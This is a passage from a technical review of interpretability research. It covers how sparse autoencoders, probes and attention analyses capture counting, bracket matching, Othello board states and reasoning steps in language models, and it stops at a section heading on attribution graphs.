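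The results differ from those for Claude in two ways. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, never in the first two, and three dimensions captured about as much of the variance as six did in Claude. The difference in dimensions may come from the experiment, since Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many. Because Sinii and Balagansky used one width, they also could not test how a model compares the count with the width. They did not intervene on the activations, so the replication confirms the curve but not the rest of the mechanism.

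The probe's accuracy was also a poor guide to how well a model predicted line breaks. Gemma 3 models predicted 63.9% to 75.1% of them, yet the probe's R² was only 0.491 in the 4B version, well below its score in Pythia-160M. Gemma 3 4B might store the count in a form that a linear probe recovers poorly, as happens with digits represented on a circle, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Sinii and Balagansky also examined public SAEs for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They ranked latents by how much their average activity varied with the character count. Many peaked at a particular count, including one in Llama that peaked near 62 characters. The peaks of the top 20 latents in each model covered nearly the whole line, and in Llama and Gemma 2 the selected latents reproduced the curve closely.

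These latents already had automatic labels, which a language model writes after reading examples of text that activate them. Sinii and Balagansky report that the labels often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in counting, though they don't say how many labels were wrong. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read examples themselves, because a passage that activates a latent at its 62nd character looks like any other passage. Someone who searched the labels for "counting" could easily and wrongly conclude that the SAE had found no counting latents.

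### Finding circles by grouping latents

Both studies could sort latents by character count because the researchers already suspected that the count mattered. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for curved features without choosing a variable in advance. They reasoned that an SAE will usually cover a circle with many latents, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions. They therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes.

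In GPT-2, this revealed circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, and in Mistral 7B, circles for days and months. To rely less on visual inspection, the researchers scored each group on whether its shape could be split into simpler features, either independent ones or ones that never occur together. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

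They then tested whether models use the circles to calculate dates, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right despite having both circles.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle in the activation at the starting day or month. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore contains most of the information the model uses about the starting day.

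The SAE's circle worked nearly as well as the probe's in layer 8 of Mistral. After the intervention, the old answer scored on average 2.01 below the new one with the SAE's circle and 2.58 below with the probe's. The SAE, which is unsupervised, found the more robust version of the feature here. In layer 6, the same SAE circle still gave a difference of 2.32 in the right direction, while the probe's had almost no effect.

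Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the representation of one day to that of another. The most likely answer passed through the days in order when they followed the curve, but jumped between days that are not adjacent when they took a straight line. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Adding a fixed direction to an activation, a common way to steer models, moves it along a straight line.

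Grouping latents by direction does not always work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared several ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Grouping by similar direction failed to separate the three concepts, while grouping by which latents are active together did much better. One reason is that latents covering neighbouring stretches of a curve can point in different directions. Latents may also cover scattered points instead of one stretch. On the curve for years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the final digit, which were active once every ten years. The comparison was small, with only three latents per concept, but it could help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable circles. They list a weak grouping method among the possible reasons.

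Grouping latents by joint activity also has problems, because some latents respond to several concepts at once. A more direct solution would be to train the dictionary to find whole curves. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a method that learns directions in blocks instead of one at a time. In a test with known curves, it recovered whole curves that a standard SAE broke into pieces. That work concerns vision models. The line-break task would be a good test of the method on language models, since researchers already know which curves it should find.

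## Brackets, board positions and program code

Programmers already know a correct procedure for matching brackets, whereas researchers had to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. A program reads the string from left to right and keeps a stack of opening brackets. It adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes it when it reaches the matching closing bracket. After "([]", the stack holds only the round bracket, so if the next character is a closing bracket, it must be round. The number of brackets on the stack is the nesting depth. Board games offer a similar check, because the moves so far determine what is on every square.

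### Many attention patterns for one task

A transformer has no stack, but attention can take its place. If a head always attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, the model can predict which closing bracket would match it. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern in trained models, which suggested that attention patterns could reveal the algorithm. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that inferring the algorithm this way is unreliable.

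Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild assumptions, such a model can be optimal at every length only if an opening bracket and its partner cancel in the second layer's attention output. They call this the balance condition. It is necessary because a matched pair can be inserted into a string any number of times without changing which bracket the model has to close next. If each pair left even a small residue, the residues would eventually outweigh everything else in the attention output, and the model could no longer determine which bracket was still open.

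This condition hardly restricts where the model attends. Suppose the second layer attends equally to every token. An opening bracket of type t at depth d could contribute a vector v(t, d), and its partner −v(t, d). For "([]", the total is then

v(round, 1) + v(square, 2) − v(square, 2) = v(round, 1)

and the MLP can read from it that the next closing bracket has to be round. (Attention averages the vectors instead of adding them, but a later normalisation step removes the effect of length.) Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with uniform attention can handle brackets at any length, and the ones they trained were more than 99% accurate. The attention pattern of such a model is the same for every string of a given length, so it contains no information about the task.

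Ordinary training also produced many different attention patterns. The researchers trained models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets of two types, nested up to 4 deep, and every model predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly. For each design, they trained 40 models from different random starting weights and compared their attention on the same 16 brackets by summing the squared differences. The average difference was 2.20 for models with information about token positions and 2.27 for models without it, not far below the 2.85 between random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to supply only bracket type and depth.

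Single weight matrices are no more reliable as evidence. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers can share any one matrix and still compute different functions, if both were made by deleting weights from the same large random network.

Their criticism applies to methods that inspect one component at a time, and they say it does not contradict work on whole circuits. The balance condition is interpretable, but it is a property of the whole layer. It also predicted performance on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, where the models did much worse, especially those that violated the condition most. A training penalty designed to reduce violations improved the models' accuracy. The experiments include no natural language, so they can't show whether attention patterns are any more trustworthy on natural language.

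### Simplified models on unfamiliar strings

Researchers often study an attention head by looking only at the few directions in which its vectors vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running models keeping only those directions. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The second layer mostly attended to the latest unmatched bracket, so the stack-like pattern does sometimes occur.

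An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector at the current token with key vectors at earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to reduce these vectors from 32 dimensions to fewer. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training.

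On strings with new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. When nesting was deeper than in training, the original predicted about 75% of closing brackets correctly. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. Replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster had similar effects. A researcher who trusted either simplification would have underestimated how well the original model generalises.

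When the simplified model made errors, it tended to attend to a bracket an even number of places away from the right one. An opening bracket and its partner always have an even number of tokens between them, and one of the strongest directions in the vectors separates odd depths from even ones. The simplified model kept this distinction but lost precision about the depth itself, which led to the errors. Whether a number is odd or even changes faster than any other property as you count, yet it was among the features that survived. The method discards directions that vary little on familiar data, regardless of how fast they vary over the integers.

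A third simplification, which does not depend on any data, gives all the attention to the token with the highest score. It matched the original model everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the model's accuracy there.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the first experiment on program code. They trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions with at most three levels of brackets. They then simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. But it was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, even though deeper nesting had caused problems with pure brackets. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, other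 parts of the context also indicate which bracket comes next.

The loss of agreement in unfamiliar languages also depended on what the model was predicting. It was small for spaces and for keywords such as "return", which depend mostly on the preceding few characters. It was larger for closing brackets, and largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current characters and copy what came next.

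Friedman and colleagues conclude that such gaps may be larger for "algorithmic" predictions, where the model has to use one feature precisely. This supports the hypothesis, though the evidence comes from small models. But language models also routinely copy names from earlier in the text when predicting prose. The relevant division may therefore be between predictions that need one exact piece of information and those that many weak clues support. Both kinds occur in language and in code.

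### Closing brackets in Python

Work on larger models suggests that single components can be informative after all. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, could complete Python statements such as `print(str(str(123` with the right number of closing brackets. The models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so they have to choose the right token in one step. All seven models were perfect with one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right.

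The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and of the MLP neurons most likely to matter, and checked which of the four tokens scored highest. In CodeLlama 7B, one head in layer 30 was almost 100% accurate for all four lengths, while the full model averaged 96%. Of the other 1,023 heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate on one length and 6 on two.

Most components were far less selective. They raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one, and the model's prediction came from the sum of many such contributions. For example, one neuron in CodeLlama raises the scores of three and four brackets when its activation is positive and the score of one bracket when its activation is negative. It can therefore help when the correct number is one or four, but with four it also raises the score of three.

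Rai, Moran and colleagues argue that the models fail because unreliable components drown out reliable ones. Multiplying the outputs of the most reliable components by between 1.1 and 2 raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% in some models, without harming their general ability to write code. The same approach improved arithmetic performance by up to about 20%.

The logit lens suits this task because the answer is a single token. But the head's accuracy is limited evidence about the algorithm. The prompts differ only in the number to print and in how many times "str(" appears, so a model could recognise four fixed phrases without counting any brackets. Even if the model does count, a head in layer 30 may only pass on a result from earlier layers. The head's accuracy is therefore compatible with Wen and colleagues' argument, which concerns how a model reaches the answer, not whether some component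 contains it.

### Sparse autoencoders on three small languages

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three artificial languages. The first consists of balanced strings with two types of bracket. The second consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, as in "plus 3 4", so the model has to track how many more expressions the operators require, though it doesn't have to calculate anything. The third is a toy version of English with nouns, verbs, adjectives and a few other parts of speech. Each transformer produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

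The researchers trained two versions of SAE on the output of the first layer. One used a loss that penalised the size of the coefficients, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues, and the other kept only a fixed number of the strongest latents. The researchers tested the SAEs by running each model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations. The table gives the percentage of strings the models produced that were valid, averaged over different SAE settings, for the best of four ways of normalising the data.

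| Language | Penalty on coefficients | Strongest latents only |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.01% | 50.0% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 33.3% | 99.9% |
| Toy English | 1.1% | 92.5% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of the same method on exact and language-like tasks, and the results for toy English fall between those for the other two languages. Technical choices mattered more than the language. SAEs scored 99.9% on arithmetic expressions with one normalisation and 0% with another.

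The latents of the better SAEs were easy to interpret. In the bracket model, one latent was active above a certain nesting depth, and others had matching values on an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. In the expression model, one latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed. The SAEs for toy English had a latent for each part of speech.

But a latent that matches a property of the input need not affect the output. Menon and colleagues fixed the "one more expression" latent at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum, and let the model finish several incomplete expressions. The model always added the right number of expressions, including in one case where it needed eight. Fixing the adjective latent in toy English had essentially no effect either, so this problem was not specific to counting. The SAE may have divided the count among several latents,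 so that the model could still get it from the others when one was changed.

The researchers then added a term to the SAE's loss to favour latents that influence the output. This term penalises the SAE unless mixing the latents of two tokens produces the corresponding mixture of their outputs. In toy English, the researchers found such latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, and changing them had the expected effects. They found none for nouns, brackets or arithmetic expressions.

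Menon and colleagues attribute this to the new term, which rewards latents whose effect on the output is nearly linear. In their toy English, only a noun can follow an adjective, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The model therefore needs attention, which is strongly non-linear, to use information from the rest of the sentence. Brackets and expressions also require attention. The method's assumption of linearity made it fail on the exact tasks, as the hypothesis predicts, but also on English nouns.

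### The board inside OthelloGPT

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves from a list of earlier moves. It never receives the board as input, and a single move can flip discs in several directions. Yet a linear probe on its activations can identify what is on each square with about 99% accuracy.

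This worked only after researchers changed the labels. They first looked for black and white discs and needed a non-linear probe. A linear probe was enough once they looked for the current player's discs and the opponent's. The network predicts moves for both sides, and a disc changes from "mine" to "theirs" whenever the turn passes. If +1 stands for black, for "mine" and for black's turn, then

colour = owner × turn

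This is a product of two on/off variables, so it has degree two. A linear probe therefore cannot read it from directions for the owner and the turn, even though the information was available in different coordinates.

The first results with SAEs were poor. In early 2024, researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on a network of this kind and looked for latents that matched individual squares. Linear probes could accurately classify 180 features, such as "this square is empty" or "this square holds an opponent's disc". Only 9 of these had a closely matching latent, and all 9 were about empty squares.

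Other researchers objected that the SAE had too little training data and that its encoder and decoder should not share weights. The number rose from 9 to 33 with separate weights and an earlier layer. The network was also weak, since about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the original OthelloGPT. But another group had already obtained very similar results with the original network, so the weak network was probably not the main problem.

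A more basic objection was that nobody had shown that SAE latents should correspond to single squares. The network has to predict legal moves, which depend on lines of discs. SAE training also penalises every active latent, so one latent for a common row of five discs incurs a smaller penalty than five latents for separate squares. One latent in the early experiment was active when five neighbouring squares in a column were all white.

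In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two scores, coverage and reconstruction, to separate these possibilities. They trained more than 500 SAEs each for OthelloGPT and a similar network trained on chess games. Coverage measures how well the best single latent matches each board feature. Reconstruction measures how well the whole board can be rebuilt from the active latents, using only latents that are at least 95% reliable as signs of some feature. Both scores penalize false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

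| Method | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAE for Othello therefore captured nearly the whole board, but seldom with one latent per square. A latent for five white discs reliably indicates that each of those squares is white, but it is inactive on most boards where only some of them are white. Reconstruction, unlike coverage, can combine many such latents. Reconstruction scores were very low for the untrained networks, which shows that the SAEs did not get the board from the list of moves alone.

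Even the coverage of 0.52 may be too low. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points out that the published scoring program leaves out empty squares but still counts them in the total it divides by, so an SAE cannot score above 0.667 on Othello. If this also affected the 0.52, the corrected value would be 0.78. Karvonen and colleagues must have scored the linear probe differently, since its 0.99 is above the limit.

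Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on OthelloGPT. Each had 8,192 latents, and the number active at a time was similar across types. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so a researcher who had tried only the worst type might have attributed its low score to the game rather than to the SAE.

The best type of SAE for detecting illegal moves also improved on the raw activations. Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and measured how far the activation shifted from one turn to the next, since illegal moves tended to produce smaller shifts. This measure ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time on the raw activations and about 75% of the time on the SAE's latents. A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 94%, so the unsupervised measure captured only part of the available information.

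### Thin training data as a rival explanation

If an SAE trained on general text works badly on code, the reason could be that its training data contained too little code, not that code requires exact computation.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* applied SAEs trained on two base models to fine-tuned versions of those models, one fine-tuned on mathematics and the other on Python code.

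| Model | Variance explained, base | Variance explained, fine-tuned | Added loss, base | Added loss, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2B, Python | 0.97 | −10.27 | 0.51 | 4.21 |

The added loss is how much worse the model predicts text when it uses the SAE's reconstruction. A negative share of variance means the reconstruction was worse than always giving the average activation. The Gemma SAE was therefore useless on the Python version, while the Mistral SAE still worked reasonably well on the mathematics version.

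These figures measure how much fine-tuning had changed each model, and are not evidence that code is harder to interpret than mathematics. The test used the SAEs' original training text, which was not selected for code or mathematics. Gemma had changed more than Mistral: the average cosine similarity between the activations of the base and fine-tuned models was 0.67 for Gemma and 0.96 for Mistral. This was partly because Gemma's Python version had also been through a separate round of training to follow instructions. Earlier work had found that SAEs for this model failed after that step alone.

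Medicine provides better evidence. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and compared them with general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. On medical text, the specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every level of sparsity. Some of this gain may come from the uniform layout of the questions, which was also in the specialised SAEs' training data. Still, medical text is ordinary language with an unusual vocabulary, so a general-purpose SAE can lose accuracy in a specialised field even when the text involves no exact computation.

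SAEs also miss features of everyday knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. Such omissions are easy to overlook in prose because there is rarely a complete list of the features an SAE should find. Othello has such a list, so omissions are much easier to see there.

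A shortage of training data cannot explain every failure, however. Menon and colleagues trained their bracket SAEs only on brackets, and even the better version preserved only half of the model's valid strings. For full-sized code models, nobody seems to have tested whether features are missing because they are rare in the SAEs' training text or because they do not lie along a direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for signs of correct and incorrect programs with ready-made SAEs from Gemma Scope, the general-purpose collection that O'Neill and colleagues used for comparison, so either explanation could account for a feature missing from those SAEs. Training a second set of SAEs of the same size on code alone, and scoring both sets on the same programs, would help distinguish these explanations.

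## Sparse features in written reasoning

Researchers can check an SAE's features against the state of an Othello board, but they have no comparable ground truth for how a model plans a solution, checks a result or abandons a failed approach in a chain of thought. They have therefore looked for reasoning features by comparing written reasoning with other text, which makes it easy to mistake features that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning for features of the reasoning itself. The studies below all use written reasoning, although models can also work through a problem without writing down the steps.

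### Finding latents by comparison

Researchers usually run the model on two collections of text, such as worked solutions to maths problems and ordinary web pages, and keep the SAE latents that are much more active on the solutions. Many studies call these latents "reasoning features" and often steer the model by adding a latent's direction to its activations while it writes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such steering made the reasoning longer and the model more confident. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) describes directions that could push a model into "over-thinking" or "incisive-thinking".

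These results are hard to interpret because reasoning has a characteristic style. Models that reason at length often write "Wait", "But" and "Let", so a latent that represents only the word "wait" would easily pass the comparison. Strengthening that latent would also make the reasoning longer, because the model would write "wait" more often, and models tend to recheck their work after writing it.

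A more recent experiment has a similar ambiguity. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on a model while it wrote out its reasoning and another while it went straight to the solution. When they suppressed the first SAE's three most active latents during reasoning, the model's mathematical formatting got worse. Suppressing one of the latents also made its reasoning longer and more repetitive. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and formatting are tightly coupled. But the most active latents need not be specific to reasoning, so these three may simply have been important for formatting.

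### A few words in ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested whether latents chosen by comparing reasoning text with ordinary text respond to more than such words. The reasoning text came from two datasets, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, and the ordinary text came from the Pile. They cut all the text into 64-token passages and recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between the average highest activations on the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation, and normally kept the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations, covering six models, several layers, both datasets and two alternative ways of ranking.

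For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few into ordinary passages. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, replacing three words, or inserting a short phrase. The candidate's result was the largest effect from any of the eight. They called d ≥ 0.8 a large effect, 0.5 to 0.8 a medium one and 0.2 to 0.5 a small one. These are some of the results for the maths dataset, in numbers of candidates:

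| Model and layer | Large | Medium | Small | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect, but only 23% to 66% showed a large one. If activations followed a bell curve, a random passage with inserted tokens would activate the latent more than a random untouched passage 56% of the time for a small effect (d = 0.2), only slightly above chance, and 71% of the time for a large effect (d = 0.8). The share with a large effect was mostly lower in the three models that Ma and colleagues added later, ranging from 1% in Gemma 2 2B to 37% in Llama 3.1 8B.

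The inserted tokens also did not always reproduce the activity on real reasoning text. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, they raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. A few very active latents therefore account for much of the match in means.

A shortage of reasoning text in the SAEs' training data does not explain the results. The SAE for the DeepSeek model was trained on many reasoning transcripts, yet 77 of its candidates on the maths dataset and 59 on the general one responded to inserted tokens. The candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 candidates for maths and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 latents, which would be surprising if the procedure found general features of reasoning.

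### Counterexamples

Some candidates did not respond to inserted tokens, so they might have represented something more abstract. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to suggest what each one detected. Gemini then wrote two kinds of test text. The first contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and was a counterexample if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. The second paraphrased passages of reasoning that had strongly activated the latent, and was a counterexample if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three counterexamples of each kind, and two rounds were usually enough.

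None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations, or the 117 from the three added models, met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. One latent was active on plans of the form "to do this, I first need to do that", but also on directions for hikers crossing a mountain pass. Another was active on text about handling parts "separately" or "individually", including a description of someone packing china. A third was active on a first-person solution to a subtraction problem about stickers, but not on an impersonal version with the same numbers and operation.

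These examples show that the latents depend on phrasing, but their interpretation also depends on what counts as reasoning. Working out how to cross a mountain pass involves ordering steps towards a goal, so a latent for planning should arguably be active there. The impersonal version of the sticker problem states the calculation without deliberating about which operation to use, so a latent that represented that deliberation would be correctly inactive.

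The criteria are also strict. A latent has to be active on reasoning, inactive on similar wording without reasoning, and stable under every paraphrase. Another model searches for exceptions and then decides whether the latent qualifies. It is unclear how many latents with an undisputed meaning, such as a topic, would pass the same test. The result is strong evidence that passing a comparison is not enough to call a latent a reasoning feature. It is weaker evidence that SAEs contain no information about reasoning, because that information could be spread over several latents or mixed with wording in one. Ma and colleagues say they have not ruled this out.

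Their steering test adds little. They amplified three latents in Gemma 3 12B, using twice each latent's highest activation on reasoning text. Accuracy on a maths competition stayed at 26.7% for one latent and fell to 20% and 10% for the others. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. Amplification this strong could damage the model's output whatever the latents represent.

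Comparing good reasoning with bad reasoning, instead of with web text, introduces a different confound. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a model's training. Some latents separated the two groups clearly, but so did a simple classifier that counted words and phrases. 99% of the high-reward solutions contained the marked final answer that the format required, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. The latents may therefore have detected whether a solution was finished. The study is small, but any search for latents that indicate good reasoning needs a text-only control like this classifier.

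Latents can also control how long a model reasons without helping it reach the right answer. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) modelled only the changes that reasoning training had made to a model's MLPs. They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 2.5% of the latents. Removing these latents shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. A language model classified about 9% of all latents as related to reasoning behaviour, including some that seemed to detect abstract stages, such as revisiting an assumption. These would be good candidates for the tests that Ma and colleagues devised.

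### Why a sparse code could prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cue words. They describe the activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue that recurs whenever the model reasons. The random vector g represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. The varying part of the activation therefore has an average squared length, or energy, of b².

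They then give the SAE a perfect dictionary W, with one latent for each of the k directions at right angles to one another, and choose the coefficients z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The best solution moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue has all its strength in one coefficient, so it loses only λ/2. The varying part divides its energy among k − 1 coefficients, each with a typical size of b/√(k − 1). As the number of dimensions grows, more of these coefficients fall below the threshold. The theorem states that the expected energy recovered from the varying part is at most

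b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the threshold divided by the typical size of a coefficient. The proof also contains a formula for the exact value, which is well below the bound. For λ/b = 0.5, the shares of the energy are:

| Dimensions (k − 1) | u | Upper bound | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

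A cue as strong as the whole varying part (a = b) would keep 56% of its energy in every row. SAEs that keep a fixed number K of latents have a similar limitation. A second theorem implies that ten latents covering 1,000 evenly used dimensions would recover at most 17% of the energy.

The loss comes from the number of directions involved, and the formula has no term for how fast the activation changes with the input or from one token to the next. A slow change that involves 144 directions would almost disappear, while a quantity that flips at every token would survive if it lay along one strong direction. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that SAEs fail on reasoning because reasoning varies rapidly.

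The theoretical model is also highly idealised, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments. An evenly spread random vector is about the worst case for a sparse method because it has no structure the method can use. Real reasoning may consist of a limited number of recurring types of step, only a few of which occur at once, and a trained SAE could assign a latent to each. The theorem also assumes that the stable direction represents a word. If a language model had one stable direction for "checking an earlier result", then by the same calculation an SAE would keep it.

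### The time scale of a latent

The experiments by Ma and colleagues were also limited because they used only each latent's highest activation from 64 tokens. This favours latents that spike on one word over latents that stay moderately active through a long argument. The SAEs have a related bias.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that the SAE loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each token. This amounts to assuming that the latents at each position are independent of those at every other, and that activations need about the same number of latents throughout a text. Neither assumption held in the two language models they examined. The activations at up to 500 earlier tokens could explain as much as 80% of the variance in the current one, and the activations occupied more dimensions as the text went on.

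An SAE latent can still stay active over many tokens, but training doesn't reward this. Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. The predictable part separated a story into events and captured the right structure in sentences that first suggest a wrong reading, such as "The old man the boat". Standard SAEs had serious problems with both tasks. These failures occurred on ordinary language, and the information the SAEs missed changes slowly along the text.

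*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the problem that Ma and colleagues raised. Wang and colleagues averaged a model's activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained an SAE on the averages. They looked for backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another, in texts from which they had removed cue words such as "wait". The chunk-level SAE detected 66% of the cases, while two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. They trained all three on the same billion tokens of the Pile, so the improvement did not require training specifically on reasoning.

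One of the two token-level SAEs had an extra loss term that encouraged neighbouring tokens to have similar latents. It also failed, so encouraging similarity was not enough, and the chunk-level SAE seems to have succeeded because it used a larger unit. However, averaging does not remove information about wording. In a random sample of latents from the chunk-level SAE, 34.8% represented a meaning or function that a simple rule about the wording could not explain, compared with 17.2% for a standard SAE.

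Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, use the reasoning step as the unit of analysis. Their encoder reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses the current step into a sparse vector. The decoder must reconstruct the current step from this vector, the problem and the earlier steps. Because the decoder already has the context, the vector only needs to contain what the current step adds.

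They trained small classifiers to predict properties of a step from these vectors and from the latents of token-level SAEs. The table shows results for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for the harder MATH-500. The token-level results are for a version that combines the latents of all tokens in a step. "Logical" means that the step follows from the earlier ones, whether or not it is correct.

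| Input to the classifier | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, MATH-500 | Logical, MATH-500 | Error in step length (tokens), MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer or average) | 70.5% | 70.7% | 55.1% | 33.3 |
| Token-level SAE | 74.4% | 86.9% | 67.4% | 30.3 |
| Step-level, from Qwen2.5 0.5B | 78.6% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 1.9 |
| Step-level, from Llama 3.2 1B | 80.6% | 86.2% | 71.9% | 1.6 |

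The largest improvement is in predicting step length, but this is the least surprising gain, since the vector must contain enough information to rewrite the step. The gains on logic and GSM8K correctness are more informative. On MATH-500 correctness, the token-level SAE did slightly better than both step-level versions. Classifiers that use SAE latents have also had mixed results on ordinary text, so the token-level scores don't point to a special difficulty with reasoning.

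Yang and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it, but the experiment does not show this because the encoder reads the finished step. The encoder and decoder are also language models trained for this task, so the sparse vector describes what a step contributes to the text and may not describe how the original model produced it.

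These results are the opposite of what the simple version of the hypothesis predicts, at least for frequency over token positions. Sparse latents represented the number of characters in a line well, even though it changes with nearly every token. Backtracking can extend over several sentences, and token-level SAEs mostly missed it once the cue words were gone.

### Detecting wrong steps from attribution graphs

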